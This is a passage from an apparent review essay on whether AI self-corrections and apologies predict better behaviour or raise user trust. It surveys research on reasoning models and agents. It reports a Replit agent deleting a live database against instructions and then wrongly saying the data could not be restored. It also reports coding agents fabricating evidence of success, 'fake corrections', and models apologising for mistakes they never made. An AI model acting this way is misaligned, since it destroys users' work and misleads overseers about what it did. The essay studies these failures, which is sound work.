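Outside such experiments, most reflection by reasoning models leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They located every point where a model reached a possible answer and compared each answer with the next. In over 90% of cases, the model repeated the previous answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of the passages between answers corrected a wrong answer.

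The text that the models wrote after their first answer made up between 17% and 48% of their output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The high share of confirmations does not by itself mean that the checks failed, since a check should confirm an answer that is right. But the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of what a useful check would do. Kang and colleagues did not count corrections that a model made before its first answer.

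d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked for something more specific: points where a model signals a change of mind and adopts a different approach. They found such shifts in 6.3% of more than a million solutions to maths problems, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. In maths, the small Qwen model was right in 14% of solutions with a shift and 33% of those without one. A larger Qwen model was right in 28% and 66%.

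Part of this gap arises because models change course more often on hard problems. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the small model's gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course causes errors, since a model may change course because an attempt is already going badly. A visible change of approach is therefore a weak sign that the final answer may be wrong, even though the wording suggests the model has fixed its mistake.

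In maths, these shifts were also less common when the model's next-word probabilities were more spread out, so they did not simply express uncertainty. By contrast, *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) closely links such wording to a model's expressions of uncertainty and finds that a model that uses it is less likely to get stuck in a loop on hard problems. The wording could therefore help a model finish even when it corrects nothing.

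Counting answers cannot reveal whether a model used a check that happened to confirm the result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this by slightly changing the numbers in a single reasoning step and measuring how much the model's probability for its original final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

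score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The second measurement accounts for steps that look unimportant only because earlier steps contain the same information. A score near zero means the step made almost no difference in either measurement. On a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those written by Kimi-K2.6. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the model wrote a correct check of its result and then ignored the check. Zhao and colleagues could sometimes correct such an error by adjusting the model's hidden states so that it used the check.

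A model can also announce a correction without making one. *FoE* (2026) describes inserting messages into a model's reasoning that signalled an error. Sometimes the model fixed the error, sometimes it refused, and sometimes it made a "fake correction", changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. In later solutions to the same problem, refusals and fake corrections became more common than real corrections.

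### Sensing a disturbance or reading the text

A "wait" in the middle of a solution follows text that the model can read back, so it doesn't show whether the model sensed anything internally. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's hidden states while it wrote and watched for corrections. They asked the model for ordinary explanations and, throughout each reply, strengthened a feature linked to an unrelated topic. A feature here is a direction in the hidden states that tends to be active for a particular topic or pattern. The method resembles concept injection, except that they did not ask the model whether it had detected anything.

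In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while researchers strengthened a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though it still included an irrelevant law of optics.

The model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 disturbed replies. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, or 3.8% of all disturbed replies. The four smaller models did this in less than 1% of replies. There were no restarts in 7,892 undisturbed replies.

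McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features whose activity differed between replies that matched their question and replies that did not. During off-topic passages that the model went on to correct, these features were 4.4 times as active as in replies without a correction, and their activity began to change before the model wrote "wait". Switching them off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, but switching off random features did not reduce them. These results might suggest that the model detected the disturbance and then reported it.

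A further experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that the model is reacting to the off-topic words themselves. The researchers took the off-topic openings of such replies and prefilled them as the start of the same model's reply, this time without any disturbance. The words were then the only unusual thing the model could detect. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the disturbed model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under the disturbance.

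Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the disturbance seems to hinder restarting. The early activity of the 26 features also fits this explanation, because the off-topic words appear before the correction, and features that respond to those words would become active before it too. The disturbed model may still have used some internal signal, but the evidence can be explained without one.

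The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain, because it often stayed on topic even though the disturbance continued. Under the same disturbance, replies scored 8.7 for relevance on average when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from a clean on-topic passage of similar length, and 54.5 after its own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the words of the correction provide a stronger context than other on-topic text, or because some internal process helps the model resist the disturbance.

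The experiments also show that a model can say "wait" more often without getting better at correcting itself. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of replies, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed about the same. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without making them more successful. This is a reason to be cautious about *Reflective Recovery* (2026), which treats more frequent use of such phrases as a sign that a model monitors its reasoning. On one set of competition problems, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the baseline, but that doesn't establish whether it detected more errors.

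### An internal signal that predicts retraction

The evidence of internal monitoring is better when models take back factual answers. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted in these separate replies, because it should have been able to recognise those mistakes. They then let the model continue from its original answer to see whether it would take the answer back.

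The models retracted only 1.5% to 26% of their wrong answers, depending on the model and the type of question. Of the answers they retracted, 77% to 99% were wrong, compared with about half of all answers. In these tests, a spontaneous retraction was therefore strong evidence of an error, but the absence of one was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

To find out what governed the retractions, Yang and Jia trained a probe on the models' hidden states, recorded while the models read true and false answers to unrelated questions. They call the probe's output the model's "belief" that an answer is correct. The probe was poor at predicting which of a model's own answers were right, but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. A model could thus identify Clinton's birthplace when asked, yet the probe's output could indicate belief in "Hillary Clinton" as a correct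 answer immediately after the model wrote it. Ordinary measures of uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than the probe did, so a model's hedges and its retractions may depend on different signals.

Yang and Jia then changed the signal by adding or subtracting a "belief" vector at the last token of the answer. Pushing it towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including many right ones. Pushing it towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero. The signal therefore influences what the model does, unlike the error signal that Yuan and colleagues could read but struggled to use. Yang and Jia's signal fits the definition of internal monitoring, although it is often wrong.

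The signal also affects whether the model keeps writing. Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped right after its answer in 74% of the birthplace and profession questions. When its belief was pushed towards "incorrect", it almost never stopped, and it often added details, such as a birthplace, that exposed the mistake. Adding the word "is" after the answer, with no change to the hidden states, raised the share of wrong answers it retracted on these questions from 26% to 57%, but made no real difference on a second set of questions, about the children of celebrities. As with "Wait", being made to continue may lead a model to find an error it had not yet detected.

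### Corrections without an announcement

Some of these studies count only corrections that a model puts into words. McKenzie and colleagues also tried to measure gradual returns to the topic, but left them out because their automated judge rated these returns far more generously than people did. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro acknowledge that their method would miss an unannounced change of approach. Both studies may therefore underestimate how often models recover from errors.

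Counting only phrases such as "wait" would have missed most of the recoveries that Phan and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1 models.

However, the findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that recovers silently may have ignored the error rather than corrected it. If a written step has almost no influence on the final answer, an error planted in that step will have little influence either, so the model could reach the right answer without detecting that the sum was false. Zhao and colleagues could steer a model's hidden states to make it rely on a step it had been ignoring. Doing this in silent recoveries could help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that had only ignored the error should start getting the answer wrong.

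Silent recovery also creates a problem for anyone who reads the working. A student who copies the method would learn the false step along with the right answer, and an engineer who finds the false step might reject a correct result. An explicit correction, such as "that should be 7, not 6", would help both.

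## Does an apology predict better behaviour afterwards?

A user can check a correction as soon as it appears, but an apology is harder to check because it often includes a promise about later answers. When the assistant in the Lisbon and Denver exchange wrote "I'll double-check time zones from now on", it implied that it would behave differently in later answers. Whether it would do so depends on what connects the apology to those answers.

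### What could carry a promise forward

Chatting with an assistant does not normally change the underlying model's weights, the numbers set during training. A promise such as "I won't do it again" can therefore affect later behaviour only if something other than the weights preserves it.

The simplest way for an apology to affect later behaviour is through the conversation itself. The model processes the earlier messages each time it replies, so the mistake, the complaint and the promise can all influence the next answer. That influence ends when the user starts a new conversation. It can end sooner if the conversation grows so long that the software drops the older messages.

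Some assistants can also save notes and load them into later conversations, and a user or company can write a standing instruction, such as "always look up time zones". These help only if the model follows them. An apology alone is not evidence that the assistant saved anything.

Developers may also use conversations to train a later version of the model, which could change its behaviour for everyone. The assistant can't promise that this will happen, because the developer chooses the training data.

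Without one of these carriers, a promise cannot affect a new session. On the blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane describes getting ChatGPT to apologise for telling her to plant her radishes too late, though it had never given her that advice. It explained the reasoning behind the supposed advice and promised to tailor its advice more closely to radishes in future. Shane points out that this would have no effect on a new conversation or on anyone else's. A saved note would have recorded a lesson from a mistake that ChatGPT hadn't made.

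In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the app's live database, although he had told it not to make changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote a long confession, calling the deletion a catastrophic failure and saying that it had panicked. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but the ordinary rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Unlike the agent's confession, that change could protect users in later sessions.

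### When the mistake stays in the conversation

Within a single conversation, the model can still read both its promise and its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied how having an earlier mistake in the conversation affects small AI agents that use software tools, but its experiments did not include apologies.

An agent uses a tool by writing a command, known as a call. If the call fails, the software usually adds the call and an error message to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Gumaan measured how having the failed call and error message in the conversation changed the probability that the model would write the same call again. Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial assistants.

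The record of a failed call made the models more likely to repeat it. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. If the models had always chosen their most likely next token, they would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded." This splits the change in the log-probability of the failed call into two parts:

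total change = Δcopy + Δmessage

Δcopy is the change when the call appears in the conversation with the neutral acknowledgement. Δmessage is the further change when the error message replaces that acknowledgement. Δcopy accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying text already in the conversation. Making the error message more detailed made no measurable difference, but quoting the failed call in it made repetition slightly more likely.

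An instruction not to repeat failed calls also left the probability almost unchanged. A promise in the model's own words might work no better, and an apology that restates the mistake adds another copy of it to the conversation. Gumaan did not test either possibility.

In a further experiment, a model with about 500 million parameters worked freely on 24 tasks under several set-ups.

| What happened after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
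|---|---|---|
| Call and error message stayed in the conversation | 31% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Software replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Software blocked the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |
| Software deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

The instruction did not significantly reduce repetition. The model solved more tasks with it, but Gumaan could not identify why. Deleting the attempt led to by far the most repetition, because it put the model back in the situation where it had made the mistake. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it tended to make the same mistake again. Starting a new conversation and asking the same question has a similar effect. Commercial assistants usually choose their words with some randomness, so they may not repeat an error as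 exactly.

In each family of models that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the larger model was less prone to repetition. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often today's leading assistants repeat their mistakes.

Larger models can also respond badly to their own failures. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that worked through the command line. The agents used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each run, annotators identified the point after which the agent never recovered.

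Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the point of no recovery. In 24%, the agent noticed that something was wrong but kept trying to fix the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. In 15%, it mostly repeated the same approach. Agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and most of this fabrication began at or after that point.

The annotators identified that point in hindsight, so it was sometimes reasonable for an agent to carry on. Zhao and colleagues studied errors, not apologies, but their results suggest why admitting a fault may not lead to better behaviour, since an agent can detect that something is wrong without identifying what. Agents responded to at least one sign of error in 92% of successful runs, and in 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible. Part of that difference is unsurprising, because responding to errors is one way to succeed.

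### Apologies before another move

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues come closer to testing apologies directly, because each model had to make another move after deciding whether to apologise. They produced 8,640 records of games between two copies of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 3. In most games, the players were also told about one earlier round and who had apologised after it.

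Players tried to avoid penalty points. In the standard version, each player received 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received none and the other received 10.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and seldom after cooperating. In games with an earlier round, GPT-5.5 was 95 percentage points more likely to apologise when it had exploited the other player than when the other player had exploited it. The difference was 97 points for Gemini and 14 for Claude. Mistral was 11 points less likely to apologise when it had exploited the other player. In games without an earlier round, Mistral apologised every time in both situations.

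Claude sometimes apologised even after both players had cooperated, but only in a "harsh" version of the game, where each player lost 5 points for mutual cooperation. They would have lost the same on average by taking turns to exploit each other, so cooperation may have looked less successful there. In a later experiment, Claude apologised after mutual cooperation in ten games, and both copies defected next in all ten. Some of its messages proposed mutual defection as a way to reduce the penalties, although it would have increased them. Claude may have misunderstood the game, in which case the same error led to both its apology and its next move.

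Whether Claude's apologies predicted more or less cooperation also depended on the situation. After Claude alone had defected, it cooperated in 73% of games if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After the other player had exploited it, Claude cooperated in 48% of games if it had apologised and 68% if it had not.

Mistral almost always apologised after it cooperated and was exploited, but it then cooperated only about 20% of the time, so its apology usually came just before it switched to defection. After apologising for exploiting the other player, GPT-5.5 cooperated next in 96% of games and Gemini in 99%. However, they almost never defected without apologising, so we can't tell whether they would have cooperated just as often without the apology. Which model was playing predicted the next move better than whether it had apologised.

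Ufeoshi and colleagues then let models offer compensation by taking on some of the other player's penalty points. For each model, the table covers the 30 games in which only that model had defected. All four models apologised in every one.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | The model then cooperated | Both players then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |
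| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 18 | 1 |

Compensation did not consistently make an apology more credible. When Claude apologised without compensation, both players cooperated in 9 of 16 games, a higher share than with compensation. Gemini cooperated every time with or without compensation, but the other player cooperated in all 8 games with it and only 4 of the 22 without it. Compensation may have persuaded the other copy of Gemini to cooperate, but Gemini chose when to offer it, which may also explain the difference. Offering compensation was only a nominal sacrifice, because the experiment ended after the next move and the transfer did not affect any later score.

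The models' stated reasons for apologising did not reliably predict better behaviour either. In games with an earlier round, Claude and Mistral both sometimes gave "repair trust" as their reason for apologising after they had defected while the other player cooperated. The model and the other player then both cooperated in about 74% of those games for Claude and 23% for Mistral.

In these games, the models made only one further move, against a copy of the same model. The experimenters also assigned the previous moves, so the models were apologising for choices they had not made. A model might behave differently after its own mistake, or over a long series of interactions with a person.

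### Naming the fault

An apology that explains what went wrong may seem more convincing than a bare "sorry". In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its writer: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and most models tended to attribute it to an adult. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

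DeepSeek V4 used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations. In the passages Lee read, the model used these words to criticise its own reasoning. Yet when DeepSeek saw the texts without being told where they came from, it was right 23% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence was 88%. It had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models.

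How often the models named stereotyping as a fault had little to do with how often they showed it. GPT-4o was right 25% of the time and mentioned stereotypes in 2 of 114 explanations, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and mentioned them in 18 of 96. Some of DeepSeek's self-criticism could still be due to its having more mistakes to explain.

The study cannot show whether DeepSeek learned from its admissions. Each session started afresh, so an explanation in one could not affect another, and Lee did not test the models again after revealing the ages. Lee suggests showing them the texts in a new order within the same session. New texts would make a better test, because a model could copy the revealed answers for the old ones. The study used only three texts, which Lee chose because they went against common expectations about age and writing style, so its accuracy figures do not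 apply to writing in general.

### Apologies when nothing went wrong

An apology can predict better behaviour only if it is connected to an actual mistake. Shane's radish example suggests that a user's accusation can be enough to make ChatGPT apologise. In other new conversations, it apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive, advising Shane to trade a cow for three beans, and releasing dinosaurs in Central Park. It might have been playing along with these obvious jokes, but the radish complaint was plausible.

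Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, examined apologies more systematically. They asked 14 models questions that called for a fact, an explanation or advice, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with a prepared criticism. Of the 32,340 replies they collected, 33% contained an explicit apology.

The models kept their original claim in 59% of replies with an apology and 68% of replies without one, so replies with an apology were only slightly more likely to change position. On the factual questions, about 96% of the original answers were correct, so almost any apology there was a response to mistaken criticism. Keeping the answer was usually right, but a user who took the apology as an admission of error might have discarded a correct answer.

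Models also apologised more often when the user complained more forcefully, even though the stronger wording gave them no additional evidence of a mistake. They apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges, such as "I don't think that's quite right", and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, such as "That's completely false".

Another language model labelled the replies. It agreed with a human annotator 97% of the time about whether a reply contained an apology, but only 71% of the time about what happened to the original claim. Much of that disagreement was about how far the reply revised the claim, so the figures for kept claims are less certain than those for apologies.

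Some models give up correct answers under pressure. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models thousands of maths problems and then questioned their answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or by suggesting that the answer should be 36, which was never correct. The researchers measured changes of answer but did not count apologies.

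After a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept about 98%. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 kept only 57% to 69%, depending on the follow-up. But that model also corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems, while GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong ones. A model that readily changes its answer may therefore be responding to the follow-up itself more than to any error it has found.

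Claude was easier to mislead when a problem had no solution. When 36 was suggested as the answer, it gave that number 1,127 times across 2,600 unsolvable problems. Lachenmaier and colleagues conclude that each model was unreliable in its own way, which makes it hard for users to know how much a change of answer means.

### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots cannot apologise, whatever they write. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a "categorical" apology, the most serious kind, in which a person accepts responsibility, feels regret and commits to reform, among other things. A recorded apology to callers on hold meets almost none of these conditions, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology does no better. But many human apologies also fall short of Smith's ideal, so this shows only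 that chatbots cannot make the most serious apologies.

In the right circumstances, saying "I apologise" performs the act of apologising rather than just describing a fact, much as an umpire's call decides a play. Magnus and colleagues' stronger argument is that this act requires a speaker with a first-person attitude towards what it has done. A chatbot can produce the word "I" because its training text contains so much first-person language, but that does not give it such an attitude.

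They also argue that accepting an apology presupposes that the speaker is accountable and can make credible commitments. This part of the argument does not depend on what a chatbot feels. A chatbot cannot keep a promise in its next session if nothing carries the promise over.

Magnus and colleagues object to treating a chatbot's words as if they were an apology. People can treat a chatbot's statement that "the train leaves at nine" as a claim and check it, without deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs. This is useful, they argue, because it directs attention to the train, whereas pretending that an apology is genuine only directs attention to the chatbot's imaginary regret.

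They allow that a chatbot's apologies would give users useful information if it apologised more for serious mistakes, or refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini came close to the second in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they seldom apologised after cooperating. ChatGPT's apologies to Shane failed this test, and the models that Alnasser and colleagues studied apologised more often when the user merely complained more strongly.

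Another reply is that a repair can matter even if the assistant feels no remorse. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users respond to different kinds of chatbot apology, separates the apology in each reply from the repair, such as a corrected fact. Ufeoshi and colleagues likewise leave aside whether a model is sincere and examine what it does next. A user who received the wrong time for a call mainly needs the right time and fewer such errors, and an assistant could provide both without feeling anything.

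This reply is consistent with Magnus and colleagues, who deny that chatbots can apologise but not that they can correct mistakes. The difference between apologising and correcting a mistake matters more when the harm is serious. Someone whose database was deleted by an agent may want the data back and a safeguard against another deletion, but may also want somebody to take responsibility for the loss. If Magnus and colleagues are right, the agent cannot do that, so a person or a company must.

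## Do apologies and visible self-corrections raise trust in the assistant?

An apology or correction may raise people's trust in an assistant even if it doesn't predict whether the next answer will be right. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested this by recruiting 120 people online to chat with "Drew", a chatbot that asked friendly questions and shared details of its own, such as a love of Italian food. When the conversation turned to health, Drew stated a common myth as fact, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and later corrected it.

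After more small talk, one group received a correction from Drew, another from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third from a webpage. Participants rated their belief in the myth before and after the correction, and then rated Drew.

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the myth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
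| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

Drew's ratings for both qualities were significantly higher when it corrected itself. But the fall in belief did not differ significantly between the groups, so correcting itself did not make the correction noticeably more effective.

### Credibility without monitoring

The researchers had chosen the myth and scripted both the error and the correction, so Drew had not detected its own mistake. A chatbot with no ability to monitor itself could have earned the same ratings. Participants still inferred abilities from the correction. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", and another trusted Drew's statements more after seeing that it could correct misinformation. But Drew had learned nothing, and one planned correction doesn't show how many other mistakes it would catch.

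Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design can't show this, because nobody rated Drew before the error and every group had the error corrected. Trust in the self-correcting Drew may have fallen, stayed the same or risen. People who never learned about the error might have trusted Drew even more. If so, a developer who wanted only high trust ratings would have no reason to make a chatbot correct mistakes that users hadn't noticed.

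People whom Drew corrected also had an extra conversation in which it gave them accurate, well-argued information, while the others last heard of Drew as the source of an error that someone else had exposed. That extra conversation could explain part of the gap in ratings. A study could test this by adding a group in which Drew debunks an unrelated myth and a webpage corrects Drew's error.

Sen and Lee also analysed fewer than 120 people. Their statistic for trustworthiness, F(2, 99), implies a sample of 102, and they do not mention the other 18 when describing the participants. Other figures imply groups of about 33, 33 and 36, so the losses were at least fairly even across groups.

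In the self-correction group, people who reported telling Drew more about themselves also changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). In the other two groups, the correlation was close to zero. Sen and Lee therefore recommend building rapport so that later corrections work better. However, participants rated the relationship after the correction, so they may have felt closer to Drew because they found it persuasive. Every correction in the experiment was right, but if rapport makes people more receptive, it could make them more receptive to mistaken corrections too.

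Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people judged agents that corrected their own errors to be more humanlike and capable than agents that made no errors.

### Which apologies people prefer

Drew's self-correction combined an admission with a detailed argument. *Who's Sorry Now* looked more closely at the wording of apologies. Its 162 participants read conversations in which a user called Alice pointed out a chatbot's mistake, and they then chose between two replies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology added a cause for the mistake, and an empathic one was "I'm so sorry" followed by a description of how the mistake could affect Alice. All the replies then made the same correction.

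In a scenario much like the exchange about Lisbon and Denver, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation. People significantly preferred the explanatory apology, in which the chatbot said it had not accounted for the time difference, to the empathic one, and they preferred both to the rote apology.

The order of preference changed when the mistake was a biased answer. Alice had said that she liked problem solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. Participants preferred the empathic apology to the explanatory and rote ones, and the explanatory apology did no better than the rote one. The explanation mentioned stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, which some participants took as an excuse. When the chatbot had invented a citation, no preference was statistically significant after the researchers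 adjusted for the number of comparisons.

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but only 4.5% called the chatbot more trustworthy and 4.9% thought it could correct itself. Among those who chose a rote apology, 61% liked that it was short and direct. People who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots tended to prefer empathic apologies, while those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour preferred explanatory ones.

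These preferences between replies may not match differences in trust. The study also had no reply that corrected the mistake without apologising, so it can't show whether any of the apologies was better than none. People were significantly more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the biased advice or the invented citation.

The preference for explanations could be a problem in practice, because a real assistant may not know why it made a mistake, whereas the researchers wrote plausible causes for each one. In Lindsey's experiments, a Claude model that accepted a planted word as its own sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. An invented explanation could please users as much as a correct one and mislead them about when the mistake is likely to happen again.

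### The same message from a person or an AI

People may judge an apology differently when they know a machine wrote it. *When Customers Know It's AI* tested this with complaints about online food delivery. Participants evaluated identical replies, labeled as either AI or human, to routine and emotionally charged complaints.

Participants considered the AI competent in routine cases. In emotional cases, they reacted negatively to its human-like language, especially when they knew it came from an AI, and they saw its empathy as inauthentic. Participants who were more familiar with generative AI were also more critical.

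The messages were the same, so the label must have caused the difference between the AI and human versions. This suggests that sounding sorry can help an assistant only so much, at least when the user is upset and knows it is an AI. It also fits the mixed results in *Who's Sorry Now*, where some people who rejected empathic apologies called them patronising, exaggerated or insincere. But users of ChatGPT or Claude always know they are talking to an AI, and many participants in that study still chose the empathic reply.

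Neither study measured whether people acted on the chatbot's next piece of advice. OwnYourAI, a website for businesses, outlines a study design that would measure both reliance on advice and confidence in it, before an error and again after an apology. Whether someone finds an apology hollow or touching may not predict whether they follow the next recommendation or check it more carefully.

### Did apologies bring students back to ChatGPT?

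Records of everyday use can show what people do after an apology. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 students at a public university in the United States, covering December 2022 to January 2024. They developed 42 categories by hand-coding a sample of the messages, then used GPT-4o to label the full set. They also examined how each student's activity in one week predicted how much that student used ChatGPT the next.

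Apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of the following week's interactions, with a coefficient of 30.75. With the other categories held constant, one standard deviation more apologies in a week predicted about 31 more interactions the week after. The second-largest coefficient, 17.52, was for asking ChatGPT to apply a theory or formula to a problem. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students find it rewarding when a broken exchange is put right, and call this "repair gratification".

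The apology result assumes that everything else stays the same, but several signs of trouble are likely to become more common in the same weeks as apologies. These had negative coefficients, including rephrased prompts (−12.62), frustration (−11.93), requests for clarification (−10.00) and inconsistent answers (−9.37). If these four counts and the apology count each rose by one standard deviation, the model would predict about 13 fewer interactions the following week. The result therefore doesn't mean that a student whose week was full of mistakes and apologies would use ChatGPT more. When categories rise and fall together, their separate coefficients can also be unreliable.

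In a second analysis, Ammari and colleagues examined how long students kept using ChatGPT. Apologies did not significantly predict this, but wrong or inconsistent answers were among the strongest predictors of longer use. This is probably because students who use ChatGPT for a long time, or for harder work, see more of its mistakes, rather than because mistakes encourage them to keep using it. The link between apologies and use in the following week could have a similar cause, since a student with a large assignment may ask many questions two weeks in a row and receive many apologies in the first.

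A student who doesn't trust ChatGPT may still use it again because the coursework requires it, and check every answer. The histories also come from early versions of ChatGPT, which often apologised for lacking abilities such as web browsing. The category included some of these apologies even though they corrected nothing. With 36 volunteers from one university, the study is better evidence of what such exchanges looked like than of what effect an apology has.

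### Apologies with and without a repair

The conversations show why counting apologies is a poor way to measure repair. One student asked ChatGPT for the mean of some scores and got the answer 11. When the student asked if it wasn't 12.167, ChatGPT apologised and agreed, and the student moved on to the next question.

The same student had a very different experience debugging a program in assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. ChatGPT apologised in 15 of the conversation's 91 turns and never produced a working fix. It apologised for "the confusion", its previous responses and the student's frustration, while the student kept reporting that the suggested number sequences did not work. The student eventually gave up and did not return to the topic.

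Ammari and colleagues counted apologies without recording whether a correction came with them, so their coefficient combines apologies with and without corrections. They acknowledge this and advise against treating the frequency of apologies as a design goal.

Even an apology that comes with a changed answer may not be a repair. Another student insisted that the answer to a statistics question was (a), when it was (b). ChatGPT first defended (b), then apologised and switched to (a), returned to (b), and finally apologised and switched to (a) again. To a student who really believed the answer was (a), this would look like the successful repair of the mean. In both cases, the student supplied the answer that ChatGPT adopted, so the change was not evidence that ChatGPT had found an error.

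### Trust after repeated failures

In an experiment with 240 people, Esterwood and Robert, at the University of Michigan, tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises to be trustworthy as responses to a robot's mistakes. None of the four fully repaired people's trust after three mistakes, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). In a University of Michigan report, Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back someone's trust.

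The words may still have had some effect, since trust can recover in part. An incomplete recovery may also be sensible. After three failures, a person has good evidence that the robot is unreliable, and another promise does little to change that. Earlier research on apologies by machines was also mixed. *AI Apology*, a review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), mentions a study in which an apology restored a robot's likeability but only partly restored its perceived intelligence.

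In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested whether real improvement affects trust more than words do. Their 300 participants judged whether a simulated AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as a circle or a dog, so people could easily spot mistakes. Others were invented shapes or obscure animals, so people had to decide whether to believe the AI.

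The AI was accurate at first, then made many mistakes, then became accurate again. Just before the recovery, four groups of participants each saw a different message, which was an apology, a denial, a promise to do better or a notice that the underlying model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message. The AI's accuracy was identical in all five groups.

Improvement without a message only partly restored trust. Adding a message about an update raised trust above its original level. An apology was the next most effective message, followed by a promise, while a denial was worse than no message. People doubted that an AI could make promises.

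Every group in this experiment saw the same improvement, so the additional trust in the update group came from the announcement. Sen and Lee overlook this when they cite the experiment as evidence that demonstrating improvement is more persuasive than promising it. People responded well to a message that gave a technical reason for better performance when better performance followed, but because the AI always recovered, the experiment can't show how they would have responded to the same message if the AI had kept making mistakes.

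An assistant could easily say it has changed when it hasn't. A reply such as "I've updated my approach" would usually describe nothing that lasts beyond the conversation. A company that has released a new model or added a safeguard can truthfully announce a change, and users could check whether the old errors have become less common.

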